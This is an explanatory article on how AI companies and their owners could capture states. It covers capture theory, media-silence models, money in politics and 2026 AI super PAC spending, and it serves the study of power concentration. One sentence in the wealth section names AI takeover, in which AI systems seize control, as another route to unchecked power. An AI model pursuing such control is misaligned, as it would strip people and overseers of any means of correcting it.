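# Corporate and political capture as a catastrophic risk from advanced AI

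## What does it mean for companies to capture a state?

Capture happens when a private interest steers a public institution into serving that interest rather than the public. Scholars have studied it for more than seventy years, mostly in regulatory bodies such as railway commissions and airline boards. Newer work extends the idea to artificial intelligence, where a handful of frontier companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, and their owners might gain lasting control over the politicians, courts and news outlets that ought to check them. Some researchers count this among the catastrophic risks from AI. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, ranks the broader danger of a few people making all the important decisions among the world's most pressing problems.

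Companies could capture a state without any AI system malfunctioning or rebelling. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats such capture as the old problem of who guards the guardians. The people who control AI may keep full control of it while everyone else has no control over them.

### From regulators to whole states

The economist Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review of the field gives the broadest definition of capture, which covers whatever special interests do to "affect state intervention in any of its forms" (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). Dal Bó also gives a narrow definition, in which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that supervise them. This leaves out too much for AI, because a company can get what it wants from a legislature or a defence ministry without dealing with a regulator of its own. But the broad definition,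 taken literally, includes too much, because it would also count a patients' charity that wins a change in drug law.

Regulatory capture, the capture of the agency or rules that govern an industry, has a stricter definition. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, apply the term only where an industry knowingly and repeatedly pushes regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone alleging capture therefore has to describe the public interest in terms that others could dispute, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry's deliberate actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

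Carpenter and Moss deliberately set a high bar for showing capture. George Stigler, whose 1971 paper gave capture theory its modern form, held that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, and that one can infer a policy's purpose from its effects. But every policy benefits someone, so finding a beneficiary is not enough to show capture. Carpenter and Moss also discuss an 1892 letter about the new federal railway commission, in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it". Later writers have often quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected, not what the commissioners later did. The same caution would apply to a leaked memo from an AI company.

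Capture also comes in degrees. Under weak capture, the industry's influence reduces the benefit of a regulation, but the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with an entirely new policy and agency. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is fairly common. The case studies in their volume, mostly of American agencies, found capture far from complete.

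An industry may want heavier or lighter rules. Dickinson expects large technology companies to promote standards that copy their own existing practices, which smaller rivals would struggle to meet. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) doubts this because the technology industry has seldom lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. It adds that teachers, hospitals, lawyers and media companies, whose livelihoods AI threatens, could just as well try to capture an AI regulator. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents pressure for lighter rules from companies that present themselves as essential to national security. Anthropic, for instance, urged the US government to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment". Under Carpenter and Moss's test, such a request establishes intent and action, but not that policy changed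 or that the public was worse off as a result.

State capture extends beyond a single agency to the laws and institutions of the state itself. *Seize the state, seize the day* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2000), a World Bank paper, described post-communist economies in which some firms had shaped "the rules of the game" to their own advantage. *State capture and development* (Dávid-Barrett, 2023) finds that captors now target three areas: the making of law and policy, its implementation through appointments and budgets, and the bodies that hold power to account, such as courts, auditors and the press. In South Africa, the Guptas, a business family, captured the state with the help of President Jacob Zuma, who wanted protection from the consequences of earlier scandals.

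Accountability bodies matter most for how long capture lasts. A firm that controls only the drafting of laws can still lose at the next election, in court, or because a reporter finds out. Media capture, in which owners, advertisers or governments control what news outlets report, removes the danger of exposure by reporters.

### Who captures whom

Groups other than companies can also capture a state. *State Capture* (Saunders and Malone, 2025), written for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, also lists family dynasties, drug cartels, religious groups and foreign governments. It includes members of the political elite too, meaning the officials, legislators, judges, party leaders and advisers who make or shape public decisions.

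A political leader can also gain control over the business leaders who captured the state. Hellman and Kaufmann's *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies* opens with Vladimir Putin's remark to Russia's business leaders in July 2000 that "you have yourselves formed this very state". The oligarchs had captured the privatisation of state assets, but according to Dávid-Barrett, once Putin was in office he decided which of them would go on profiting.

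Democracies have milder versions. The Independent Institute's *Rethinking Regulatory Capture* argues that a firm that depends on a favour from the state has to keep giving the state something in return, citing Disney as an example. In 1967 Florida in effect let the company run its own local government around Walt Disney World. After Disney opposed a bill in 2022 that the legislature and Governor Ron DeSantis supported, the state took away the company's control of that government. AI companies are similarly exposed. In 2026 the US government classified Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax its limits on military use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Stead and Hobbs call that dispute a warning shot in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*.

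Companies capturing the state is only one version of the worry. Dávid-Barrett finds that the distinction between political and economic elites is blurred in most detailed case studies. With AI, a merger of the two groups may be more plausible than one taking control of the other. Which group leads may make little difference to everyone else.

### Lobbying, bribery and wealth

Lobbying is lawful and often useful, since legislators need to hear from the people a law will affect. Dávid-Barrett uses the word "improper" to distinguish capture from lobbying, which implies that the same group could have sought the same influence properly. The line between the two is not sharp, and Saunders and Malone concede that suspicious conduct can be hard to tell from robust party politics or competitive business. Francisco E. Beneke Avila, whose research appears in ProMarket's *Regulatory Capture* series,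 proposes a multi-factor test under which European competition authorities could intervene when a firm's political activity lessens competition. In the same series, Nicholas Short, Sophie Hill and Jacob Brown describe an "ideological capture" in which experts settle which goals a regulator may consider at all. This makes the line even harder to draw, because such capture can occur without lobbying.

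Bribery typically buys an exception to a rule, such as an early permit or an inspector who looks away, whereas companies that capture a state get the rule itself written in their favour. They may use bribes to do this, as they did in the post-communist cases, but they don't have to. Daniel Kaufmann, writing for the development organisation R4D, calls state capture a "privatization of the rules of the game" and points out that it can be legal, because the captors change the law to permit what they do.

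Wealth on its own isn't capture. A company can grow enormous and still lose in parliament and in court. But wealth and capture tend to occur together. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of concentration in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Luigi Zingales's argument that a firm which dominates its market has both good reason to seek political power and the resources to get it, and that this power then protects its dominance. If this cycle continues far enough, it ends in power concentration, where a small group can make decisions that bind everyone else, with little effective check. Capture is one route to that outcome. Others would be a coup or an AI takeover, in which AI systems rather than their owners seize control.

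### Three channels

Companies can reach public decisions by many routes. Three of them bear most directly on whether anyone can stop a captor.

In the most familiar form of capture, companies influence politicians and regulators with campaign money, lobbying and jobs. Retired South Korean government officials, for example, commonly moved into influential private posts in the shipping industry. Some observers blame this revolving door for part of the regulatory failure behind the sinking of the Sewol ferry in April 2014, which killed more than 300 people.

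Media ownership is another means of state capture. Silvio Berlusconi governed Italy while his family's company owned the country's three largest private television channels. Governments can also gain power over the media by controlling broadcast licences, which Dávid-Barrett includes among the methods of capture.

Litigation is a tool of capture that gets less attention. A rich plaintiff can silence a critic who cannot afford a defense by filing a "strategic lawsuit against public participation" (SLAPP), which works through cost and delay even if the plaintiff would eventually lose. Dávid-Barrett describes corrupt rulers who fight off challenges in the courts of countries with a stronger rule of law than their own. Courts can also stop captors, provided that officials obey them. When Sri Lanka's government withheld the money for local elections in 2023, the Supreme Court issued orders to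 let the vote go ahead. Parliament threatened an inquiry into the judges, and the president refused to accept the court's eventual ruling. According to Saunders and Malone, the standoff ended only when the presidency changed hands after the 2024 election.

### The argument in four steps

Carvalho, Stead and Hobbs and 80,000 Hours each supply part of the case for treating capture as a catastrophic risk from AI. The case has four steps, all of which are necessary.

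1. AI makes a few actors rich, and the state comes to need them. Stead and Hobbs report that in the first quarter of 2026 Nvidia accounted for 83% of the AI chip market by value, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Carvalho describes what might follow. Policymakers under pressure from foreign rivals give AI development its own lenient legal regime, the favoured companies absorb other industries, and security concerns then draw those companies into the security state. Späth and Molinero Junior (2025), in *Infrastructural Capture*, see a loop of privatisation and dependency in the US federal government already. The question that tests this step is how control of AI could become political power.

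2. These actors gain influence over the institutions that check them. Much of the relevant evidence is older than modern AI. It concerns how much political influence money buys, how far a media owner can change politics, and when lawsuits entrench power rather than check it. A newer question is whether AI systems can shift public opinion for those who control them.

3. They use that influence to prevent correction. This is entrenchment, the use of present power to make that power harder to remove later. Myanmar's 2008 constitution gives a bare example. Amendments needed the approval of more than 75% of parliament, and the military held 25% of the seats, so every other member voting together would still fall short. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sketches a corporate or national equivalent, in which an early leader in AI uses a temporary advantage to shape regulation at home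 and abroad in its own favour. This step depends on why a small group can keep winning against a large majority, and on what happened in countries where politicians, courts and media were all under the same influence.

4. The result is severe and may not be reversible. A state of affairs that lasts indefinitely, or for an extremely long time, is a lock-in. 80,000 Hours gives two reasons to fear one: strikes and uprisings lose their force if machines do the work and the fighting, and a government of AI systems could go on serving a leader's values after the leader's death. What has to be settled is whether power gained through capture could become permanent, whether capture is a distinct risk at all, and how likely it is.

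Carvalho argues that the first step depends on how well the leading companies can keep rivals from catching up. If catching up is cheap, the concentration may never form. Carvalho also presents the whole scenario as a tail risk rather than a forecast. On the later steps, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Most accounts of corporate power in AI cover the concentration in far more detail than the failure of correction.

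### What counts as catastrophic

At the extreme, capture could lead to mass harm. 80,000 Hours cites the Khmer Rouge, who killed a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, as an example of what a small group can do when nobody can restrain it. Carvalho's worst case is on a larger scale, with most of humanity impoverished and possibly exterminated because an elite with capable AI and robots no longer needs other people's work.

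The other extreme is the permanent political exclusion of most people, which need not involve any killing. Stead and Hobbs define this extreme case as one in which AI lets a single actor or small group acquire enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. Neither a monopoly nor a dictatorship in one country, however brutal, meets this standard. The regulatory failure behind the Sewol disaster, which killed hundreds of people, falls far below it.

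Not everyone will agree that political exclusion alone is a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that AI could create so much wealth that people with no political say would live better than the very richest do today. Anyone who values having a say in their future for its own sake would still call that a catastrophe. People who value the vote only as protection have less reason to, but they still have some, because the comfort would last only as long as those in power chose to provide it.

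## Why can a small group win against a large majority, and keep winning?

Suppose a legislature is considering a rule that would give five firms $1 billion each and cost 300 million people $20 each. The firms would gain $5 billion and the public would lose $6 billion, leaving the country $1 billion poorer. The losers outnumber the winners by 60 million to one, and in a democracy they could vote out anyone who supported the rule. They often don't, for reasons economists have spent some sixty years explaining.

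### Concentrated gains and scattered costs

The economist Mancur Olson gave the core of the explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Someone who wants to stop the rule has to learn that it exists, work out what it costs, and then write letters or give money. For most people, saving $20 isn't worth that much trouble. And if other people defeat the rule, those who did nothing save the $20 anyway. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and it arises even when nobody is being foolish. If a campaign against the rule cost $50 million, or 17 cents a person, everyone would be far better off if everyone paid. But one person's 17 cents wouldn't change the outcome, so a self-interested person keeps it.

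One of the five firms could pay for a $50 million lobbying campaign alone, let the other four benefit without paying, and still come out $950 million ahead. In Olson's terms, the firms are a "privileged" group because at least one member gains enough to act for the whole group alone. The 300 million people are a "latent" group, which is so large that nobody notices whether any one member contributes.

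Latent groups do sometimes organise, but Olson thought they needed either compulsion or a reward that only contributors receive. He called the second route the by-product theory. As Econlib describes it, an organisation sells its members something they want and uses the surplus to lobby. For example, a motoring club that sells breakdown cover can afford a lobbyist on road taxes. The people harmed by an obscure $20 rule have no such organisation to lobby for them.

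American oil import quotas were close to a real version of the example. George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), put their cost to consumers at $5 billion or more a year, roughly $25 for every American, and reckoned that $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the industry just as well. He argued that the refiners didn't ask for cash because they would have had to share it with every new refiner the subsidy attracted. An industry with political power therefore tends to want things other than money, such as limits on new competitors, restraints on substitute products, or help in fixing prices. By 1971, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. Such favours protect the profits that pay for further lobbying, which helps explain why winners keep winning.

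Stigler was certain that voters would have rejected the oil quotas in a direct and informed vote. But holding a vote on every quota and subsidy would be ruinously expensive, so voters give their representatives wide discretion. A voter who dislikes the $20 rule can punish a legislator for it only by giving up whatever else that legislator stands for.

Dickinson applies Olson and Stigler to AI and concludes that legislatures should mostly leave it to existing general law, because the best-organised companies will shape any new statute. The reasoning is sound but incomplete, because a legislature that passes nothing may also be captured. Five firms that would each lose $1 billion from a rule protecting the public have as much reason to block it as they would have to seek a law that gained them the same amount, and the public has just as little reason to fight back.

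### The price of silence

The scattered public has one inexpensive source of help in newspapers and broadcasters, which can tell millions of people about the rule at once and earn money by doing so. This gives a captor a reason to pay them to stay silent. In *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand*, Besley and Prat (2006) worked out how much the captor should have to pay.

The captor in the model is a politician in office. If the politician is bad, news outlets may find proof. Before they publish, the politician privately offers each outlet something to stay silent. This could be a bribe or a regulation that helps another of the owner's businesses. Outlets that publish split a fixed amount of audience revenue equally, and one published report is enough to inform every voter.

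Suppose that a story would bring in revenue of 12 and there are five outlets. The politician gains nothing unless every outlet stays silent, so an outlet that receives an offer can infer that all the others are about to accept theirs. If it refuses, it will be the only one with the story and will earn the full 12. The politician therefore has to pay each outlet 12, even though each would earn only 2.4 if all five published. If staying in office is worth 50 to the politician, the politician can silence four independent outlets for 48, but five would cost 60, so the story comes out.

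In general, with *n* outlets, audience revenue *a* and a stake of *r*, the politician can buy silence as long as *n* × *τ* × *a* is no more than *r*. The term *τ*, which is 1 in the example, measures how hard it is to get value to an outlet. Laws against bribery are one thing that raises it.

If one person buys all five outlets, silencing them costs only 12. Besley and Prat don't model common ownership, but this price follows from their revenue assumption. The five outlets split one audience, so their owner earns 12 from the story whether one of them carries it or all of them do. In reality, five outlets would probably reach more people than one, which would raise the price above 12. Other features of ownership lower it. Besley and Prat expect an outlet that belongs to a larger business group to be easier to influence than an independent one, because the government can reward the group elsewhere.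 If that halves *τ*, the same 50 buys the silence of eight separately owned outlets instead of four.

The formula also implies that a larger stake requires more independent outlets to keep the news free. With a stake of 500 rather than 50, it would take 42. A simple count of outlets can mislead, though. In one extension of the model, outlets choose how much to spend on reporting, and a few invest heavily while many invest little. Only the heavy investors learn of a well-hidden story, so the politician needs to pay only them. If only three of a country's thirty outlets can uncover the story, the politician can buy silence for 36.

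Besley and Prat compared their predictions with data from 88 countries. Where the top five newspapers held more than 75% of the market, corruption was higher and the head of government had been in office for an average of 10.8 years, compared with 5.3 years elsewhere. They call this evidence crude and warn against inferring causation from it. Long tenure could easily lead to a concentrated newspaper market, since a leader who has held power for a decade has had plenty of time to reshape it. The very high bribes that Peru's intelligence chief paid to media owners under President Alberto Fujimori fit the pricing argument better than the cross-country averages do.

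The model generously assumes that outlets can't invent stories, so the captor can only hide true ones, and that voters believe what they read and act on it. If people trusted only their own side's outlets, one honest report would no longer be enough to inform the electorate. Besley and Prat cite research in which adding outlets can make bias worse when readers want their existing views confirmed. They also leave out captors who persuade voters directly, a case covered by newer models of AI-driven persuasion. And a company, unlike the politician in their model, may find it simpler to buy an outlet than to keep paying it.

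### Buying back lost power

*Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2008) explains why the old winners may keep winning even after a reform, such as extending the vote or setting up an independent agency. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) lists the paper in its background to the economics prize, which Acemoglu and Robinson shared that year with Simon Johnson.

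Acemoglu and Robinson separate formal power, which comes from constitutions and laws, from informal power, which comes from wealth, weapons or the ability to organise. In their model, a small elite and a large body of citizens compete in every period. The elite's power depends on how much its members spend on things like lobbying, bribery and private force. The citizens' power varies randomly, because large groups occasionally manage to mobilise, and is higher by a fixed amount in a democracy. The stronger side sets the economic rules for that period and chooses the political system for the next. Citizens could also spend money on influence, but the model implies that none will, because each has so little to gain, as Olson argued.

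Suppose the democratic bonus is worth 10 units of power, the elite has five members, and each unit of spending buys one unit of power. Under democracy, each member spends 2 units more than under the dictatorship, which cancels the bonus and leaves the elite's chance of winning exactly the same. The match is exact because each member keeps spending until one more unit would cost more than the improved chance of winning is worth. Control of the rules is worth the same under either system, so the members stop spending at the same odds.

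Those odds are below 100% because the citizens' random surges have no upper limit in the model, and in some periods the citizens win. Acemoglu and Robinson explain why elite control keeps coming back after reforms, but they don't show that it can become permanent.

Full cancellation also requires that influence spending work as well in a democracy as in a dictatorship, and that each extra unit of influence cost no more than the last. Partial cancellation is more plausible. If elections or a free press make the spending less effective, the elite wins back only part of what it lost, and democracy does help the citizens.

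One result is that a bigger democratic bonus can backfire on reformers by leaving the elite in control more often, because its members have more to lose and spend more to avoid losing. If the bonus is large enough, however, spending against it is no longer worthwhile, so the elite can give up and democracy becomes permanent. Whether that happens may depend on what everyone expects. The backfire effect also relies on the special conditions above. Without them, a bigger bonus could leave the elite in control either more or less often.

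Acemoglu and Robinson then assume, realistically, that it is harder to abolish elections than to bend economic policy. They call the outcome captured democracy. Elections continue, citizens keep supporting democracy because it provides public services they value, and the elite gets its preferred economic rules even more often than it would under a dictatorship. They acknowledge that the comparison with dictatorship depends on the mathematical form they chose, but the broader idea that working elections can coexist with policy written for a few does not.

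Acemoglu and Robinson's main historical case is the American South. After the Civil War former slaves had the vote, but the planters kept their large estates, cheap labour and political control through intimidation, lynching and laws that took the vote away from Black citizens again. More effective reform took almost another century. Acemoglu and Robinson contrast this with England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament and ended established trading monopolies. Ending the monopolies mattered because it removed some of the profits that made political influence worth buying.

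### Money and power in a circle

The elite in that model earns more whenever it wins, but those earnings don't increase its power in later rounds. Luigi Zingales, in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), adds this link between earnings and power. He calls the result the "Medici vicious circle", after the Florentine banking family who used their fortune to gain political power, which they then used to protect their wealth. Firms in a competitive market have little profit to spend on politics, so the circle starts with dominant firms.

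This kind of circle keeps growing only if each round of political spending brings in enough profit to fund a larger one. Suppose a firm spends 10% of any extra profit on politics. If each dollar spent brings in $8 of further profit, each round is four-fifths the size of the one before, and the process dies out. At $12 per dollar, each round is a fifth larger than the last. Zingales's essay contains no formal model and does not estimate which case applies to real companies. He does suggest what might move them from one to the other, including the state of the media market, the independence of prosecutors and courts, and the rules on campaign finance. A firm that weakens any of these increases the return on its later political spending.

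The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), a free-market think tank, objects that Zingales overlooks the possibility of governments taking control of corporations. The objection is a strong one, because Russia's oligarchs and Disney both lost favours that governments had granted them. A firm that has grown rich on political protection has more to lose from a hostile government than one that never needed protection, so relying on that protection can leave a company both powerful and vulnerable.

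### Rivals, free riders and voters who notice

In the $20 example only one side is organised, but often both are. Stigler's own test case was a dispute over truck weights in the early 1930s, when American railways wanted strict limits and farmers who owned trucks did not. He compared the limits across the states and found that they were higher where farmers had more trucks, where rail journeys were long enough that trucks posed little threat to the railways, and where the roads were better. Together, the three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks.

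The railways, then, got what they wanted only where no other strong interest opposed them. The result for roads is weaker evidence for the theory, because a regulator serving the public would also allow heavier trucks on stronger roads. Stigler describes all three factors as statistically significant, but for six-wheel trucks the road measure falls well short of the usual threshold. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* treats this competition between interest groups as the essential mechanism in Stigler's account. But such competition doesn't reliably protect the public, since railways and farmers could have made a deal that harmed everyone who owned neither a railway nor a truck.

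Rivalry among elites can remove one group from power without ending capture. Acemoglu and Robinson leave out this rivalry by assuming that every member of the elite wants the same thing and that its membership never changes. They concede that this misses an important pattern. After independence in much of Africa, and after political upheavals in Bolivia and Mexico, new elites replaced the old ones and continued their worst policies.

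Elites have free riders too. If the lobbying campaign in the opening example cost $2 billion instead of $50 million, no firm would pay for it alone. At least three of the five firms would have to share the bill before any of them made a profit, and each would prefer to be one of the two that didn't pay. In Acemoglu and Robinson's main model, a larger elite wins less often because each member has a smaller share of the prize and contributes less, although they note that the effect becomes ambiguous under more general assumptions. Even a successful industry has to keep its weaker members happy. The smallest oil refiners, for example, received import quotas worth 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8%. Merging the five firms into one would eliminate both the free riding and the side payments, which is a political reason to worry about concentration, apart from its effect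 on consumer prices.

Voters sometimes notice, and the protections Stigler used as examples did not last. President Nixon ended the oil quotas in 1973, and Congress opened the airlines to competition in 1978 and trucking in 1980, over the objections of most of the firms concerned. The theory of concentrated gains allows for such defeats, but it would not have led anyone to expect three within a decade.

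The theory also fits small losses better than large ones. People who overlook a loss of $20 would notice losing $20,000, and would be even more likely to notice losing any say in how they are governed, so a captor who wanted that much would have to take it gradually or keep it hidden. But awareness solves only half of Olson's problem. However much each person stands to lose, one more protester or donation hardly changes the result, and the risks of going first can be severe. People living under a dictator usually know how much the dictator harms them, but most still wait for someone else to act first.

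## How much political influence does money buy, and how much has the AI industry gained?

Whether Zingales's circle of money and power keeps growing depends on the return on political spending. That return is hard to measure, partly because a donor may get a meeting with a legislator without changing the legislator's vote, and a changed vote may not change the law. There is fairly good evidence that money buys meetings, but much weaker evidence that it changes votes or laws. The AI industry's record in American politics up to late 2026 is poor in elections and mixed in policy.

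### Meetings

In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal American campaign group, asked 191 members of the House of Representatives to meet some of its local supporters, who wanted Congress to ban a chemical. All of the supporters had given money to political campaigns, but the group told only some of the offices. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into sets of three with similar legislators and randomly picked one from each set to receive an email describing the visitors as "active political donors". The emails to the other two described them as "concerned constituents" and were otherwise identical.

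Eight of the 64 offices that expected donors (12.5%) sent a member of Congress or a chief of staff, compared with three of the 127 that expected ordinary constituents (2.4%). These counts are small, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a gap this large would have arisen less than 1% of the time if the donor label had made no difference. Donors got more senior people but not more meetings overall. About half of the offices in each group agreed to a meeting, and the rate was slightly lower for donors.

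The emails said only that the visitors had given to campaigns, without specifying whether the legislator had received any of the money. Kalla and Broockman point out that a large donor who knows the legislator personally probably gets at least as much access. They also concede that some offices may have read the word "donors" as a sign that the group cared unusually strongly about the bill. It is unknown whether the meetings mattered. Only nine legislators signed on to the bill during the study, in the same proportion in both groups, and Congress never voted on it.

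Donors don't get special treatment from every official. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez found no advantage for donors when they tested how municipalities in five US states complied with freedom-of-information requests (*Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*). The two results are compatible, because a clerk can answer a records request by following the law, whereas a meeting takes up the time of a powerful person who has to turn others away.

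### Votes

*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviews about 40 studies that compared donations with legislators' recorded votes. In roughly three out of four, donations had no detectable effect on votes or seemed to make legislators less likely to vote as the donors wanted.

"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" refers to a puzzle that the economist Gordon Tullock raised in 1972. If policy is for sale, the price is strangely low. Candidates, parties and interest groups spent about $3 billion on the 2000 elections, when the federal government was spending close to $2 trillion a year. Ansolabehere and his co-authors concluded that most donors weren't buying policy. Most of the money came from individuals, who gave modest sums to causes they liked and gave more as their incomes rose. Politicians who can raise money that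 way have little need to offer companies policy in exchange for donations.

That argument is out of date in one respect. In 2010 the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision freed corporations and other independent groups to spend without limit on elections. This led to super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. A few very rich donors can now supply much of the money in a race. But the puzzle about price remains. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted over $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to industry-affiliated super PACs and nonprofits before the 2026 midterms. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, so the donations equal about a hundredth of 1% of their combined value. If laws could be bought at that price,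 one would expect the industry to buy many more.

The absence of a link between donations and votes could also be misleading. Suppose an industry gives nothing to 100 legislators who already agree with it and $50,000 each to 20 who don't, and the money wins over five of the 20. The donations worked, yet only a quarter of the legislators who received them vote with the industry, compared with all of those who received nothing. Conversely, an industry that gives only to legislators who already agree with it will appear to have bought votes it would have had anyway.

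Money can also influence votes without being spent. A legislator who has never received a dollar from an industry may vote with it to keep the industry from funding an opponent. Kalla and Broockman cite an analogy with armed robbery, in which police who studied only the guns that were fired would badly underestimate how much guns help robbers. Donation totals miss this kind of influence, which the AI industry's election strategy depends on.

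### Whose preferences become law

Another way to measure influence is to ignore donations and look at who gets the policies they want. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) studied 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated support among middle-income people and among the affluent, defined as people richer than 90% of the population. They also recorded the positions of major interest groups and checked whether the change happened within four years. Proposals with 20% support among the affluent had about an 18% chance of adoption, compared with about 45% for those with 80% support. With the views of the affluent and the interest groups held constant, the views of middle-income people made almost no difference.

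Press reports treated this as proof that the United States was an oligarchy, but several political scientists thought the data could not support that conclusion. Omar Bashir (2015) argued that the statistical model was liable to greatly underestimate the influence of average citizens, because their opinions track those of the affluent so closely. Peter Enns (2015) pointed out that if the two groups mostly want the same things, a government that listened only to the rich would still give middle-income people most of what they wanted. Gilens replied that representation by coincidence isn't much comfort, since it fails when the two groups' interests diverge.

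*When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the affluent and the middle class took the same side on about 90% of the proposals it studied. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%.

A 53 to 47 split is far from oligarchy, but the tally gives every proposal equal weight and omits those too obscure for pollsters to ask about. Olson's theory predicts that organised interests do best on those obscure proposals. The "affluent" here are also comfortable professionals rather than billionaires. Gilens and Page's estimate for business groups is more relevant to corporate capture, and the replies mostly do not address it. None of these studies measures how much political influence the owner of a frontier AI company could obtain.

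### Two networks of AI money

Two rival networks have done most of the AI-specific election spending. One of them, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and wants light regulation, with a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Including money from Andreessen and Horowitz's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, these donors have provided $125 million.

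Public First wants stronger safeguards and opposes a federal freeze on state laws unless adequate national rules replace them. Its biggest known backer is Anthropic, which has given $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action. The two networks agree on some issues, such as protecting children online, but disagree most about whether federal law should override state laws.

Both networks have one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes an ad from Leading the Future's Democratic arm that praised a Utah candidate for having "fought back against MAGA". The Republican arm called a Texas candidate a "MAGA warrior". Public First's arms likewise praised or criticised President Trump depending on the audience. None of these ads mentioned AI. Koltai's organisation, Bellingcat, examined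 more than 300 online video campaigns, and many of the other ads didn't mention it either.

Leaving AI out of its ads makes sense for a group whose views are unpopular, but it also makes election results harder to interpret. Voters who choose a candidate for opposing Trump haven't endorsed a national AI rulebook, though the winner still knows who paid for the ads. In Stigler's account, voters have to accept or reject a legislator as a package, and these voters weren't told that the package included AI policy.

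Neither network is fully open about its money. Super PACs must name their donors, but Public First Action is a "social welfare" nonprofit and does not have to. It had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Only $20 million of that had come from Anthropic, and the public cannot tell where most of the rest came from. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* notes the irony, since the group campaigns for transparency from AI companies. Anthropic bars its donations from being spent on elections, but the nonprofit has passed about $24 million to super PACs. This restriction may change little, because Anthropic's money can pay for other work and free up other donors' money for campaigns.

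In a complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), Campaign Legal Center alleges that Leading the Future's two arms hid what they were buying by paying shell companies. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026), the complaint says that each arm sent more than 90% of its spending to two Delaware corporations, which had registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses.

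### The Bores race

The networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI, was running for the Democratic nomination in a Manhattan congressional district. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Estimates of what Public First and its allies spent for him range from about $13 million to $19 million, depending on the date and which groups are counted.

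Bores came second in June to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher then promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores and told both companies that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Rogelberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that people had expected Lasher to win anyway, and that he had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. One race with large sums on both sides can't show whether the $8 million spent against Bores caused his defeat, or whether the $19 million spent for him helped.

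Leading the Future may not have cared much who held the seat. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. A legislator who pushes AI rules without the industry's input can expect a well-funded opponent. If ten state legislators watched the Bores race and dropped their own bills, the money was well spent, though the effect would never show in election results. Public First's spending sends the opposite signal, that a legislator who writes such rules will have a rich ally. A politician who watched the Manhattan race could draw either lesson, or could do as Lasher did and support the rules without becoming known for them.

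### The Fairshake model

The AI networks copied this approach from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake built a very large reserve, spent some of it punishing candidates who wanted tougher crypto rules, and supported friendly candidates in both parties. It spent nearly $200 million on the 2024 elections. Its best-known target was Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, and Fairshake claimed credit when he lost.

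That credit was doubtful, because Trump won Ohio by 11 points in 2024 while Brown lost by less than four. But legislators could not know how Brown would have done without Fairshake's money, and for a threat to work, they only had to think that the money might have made the difference. In July 2025 Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first major federal law on cryptocurrency, which had passed the Senate with the votes of 18 Democrats. Fear of Fairshake plausibly moved some of them, but others may have wanted rules for a growing market, and Trump had promised to help the industry in any case.

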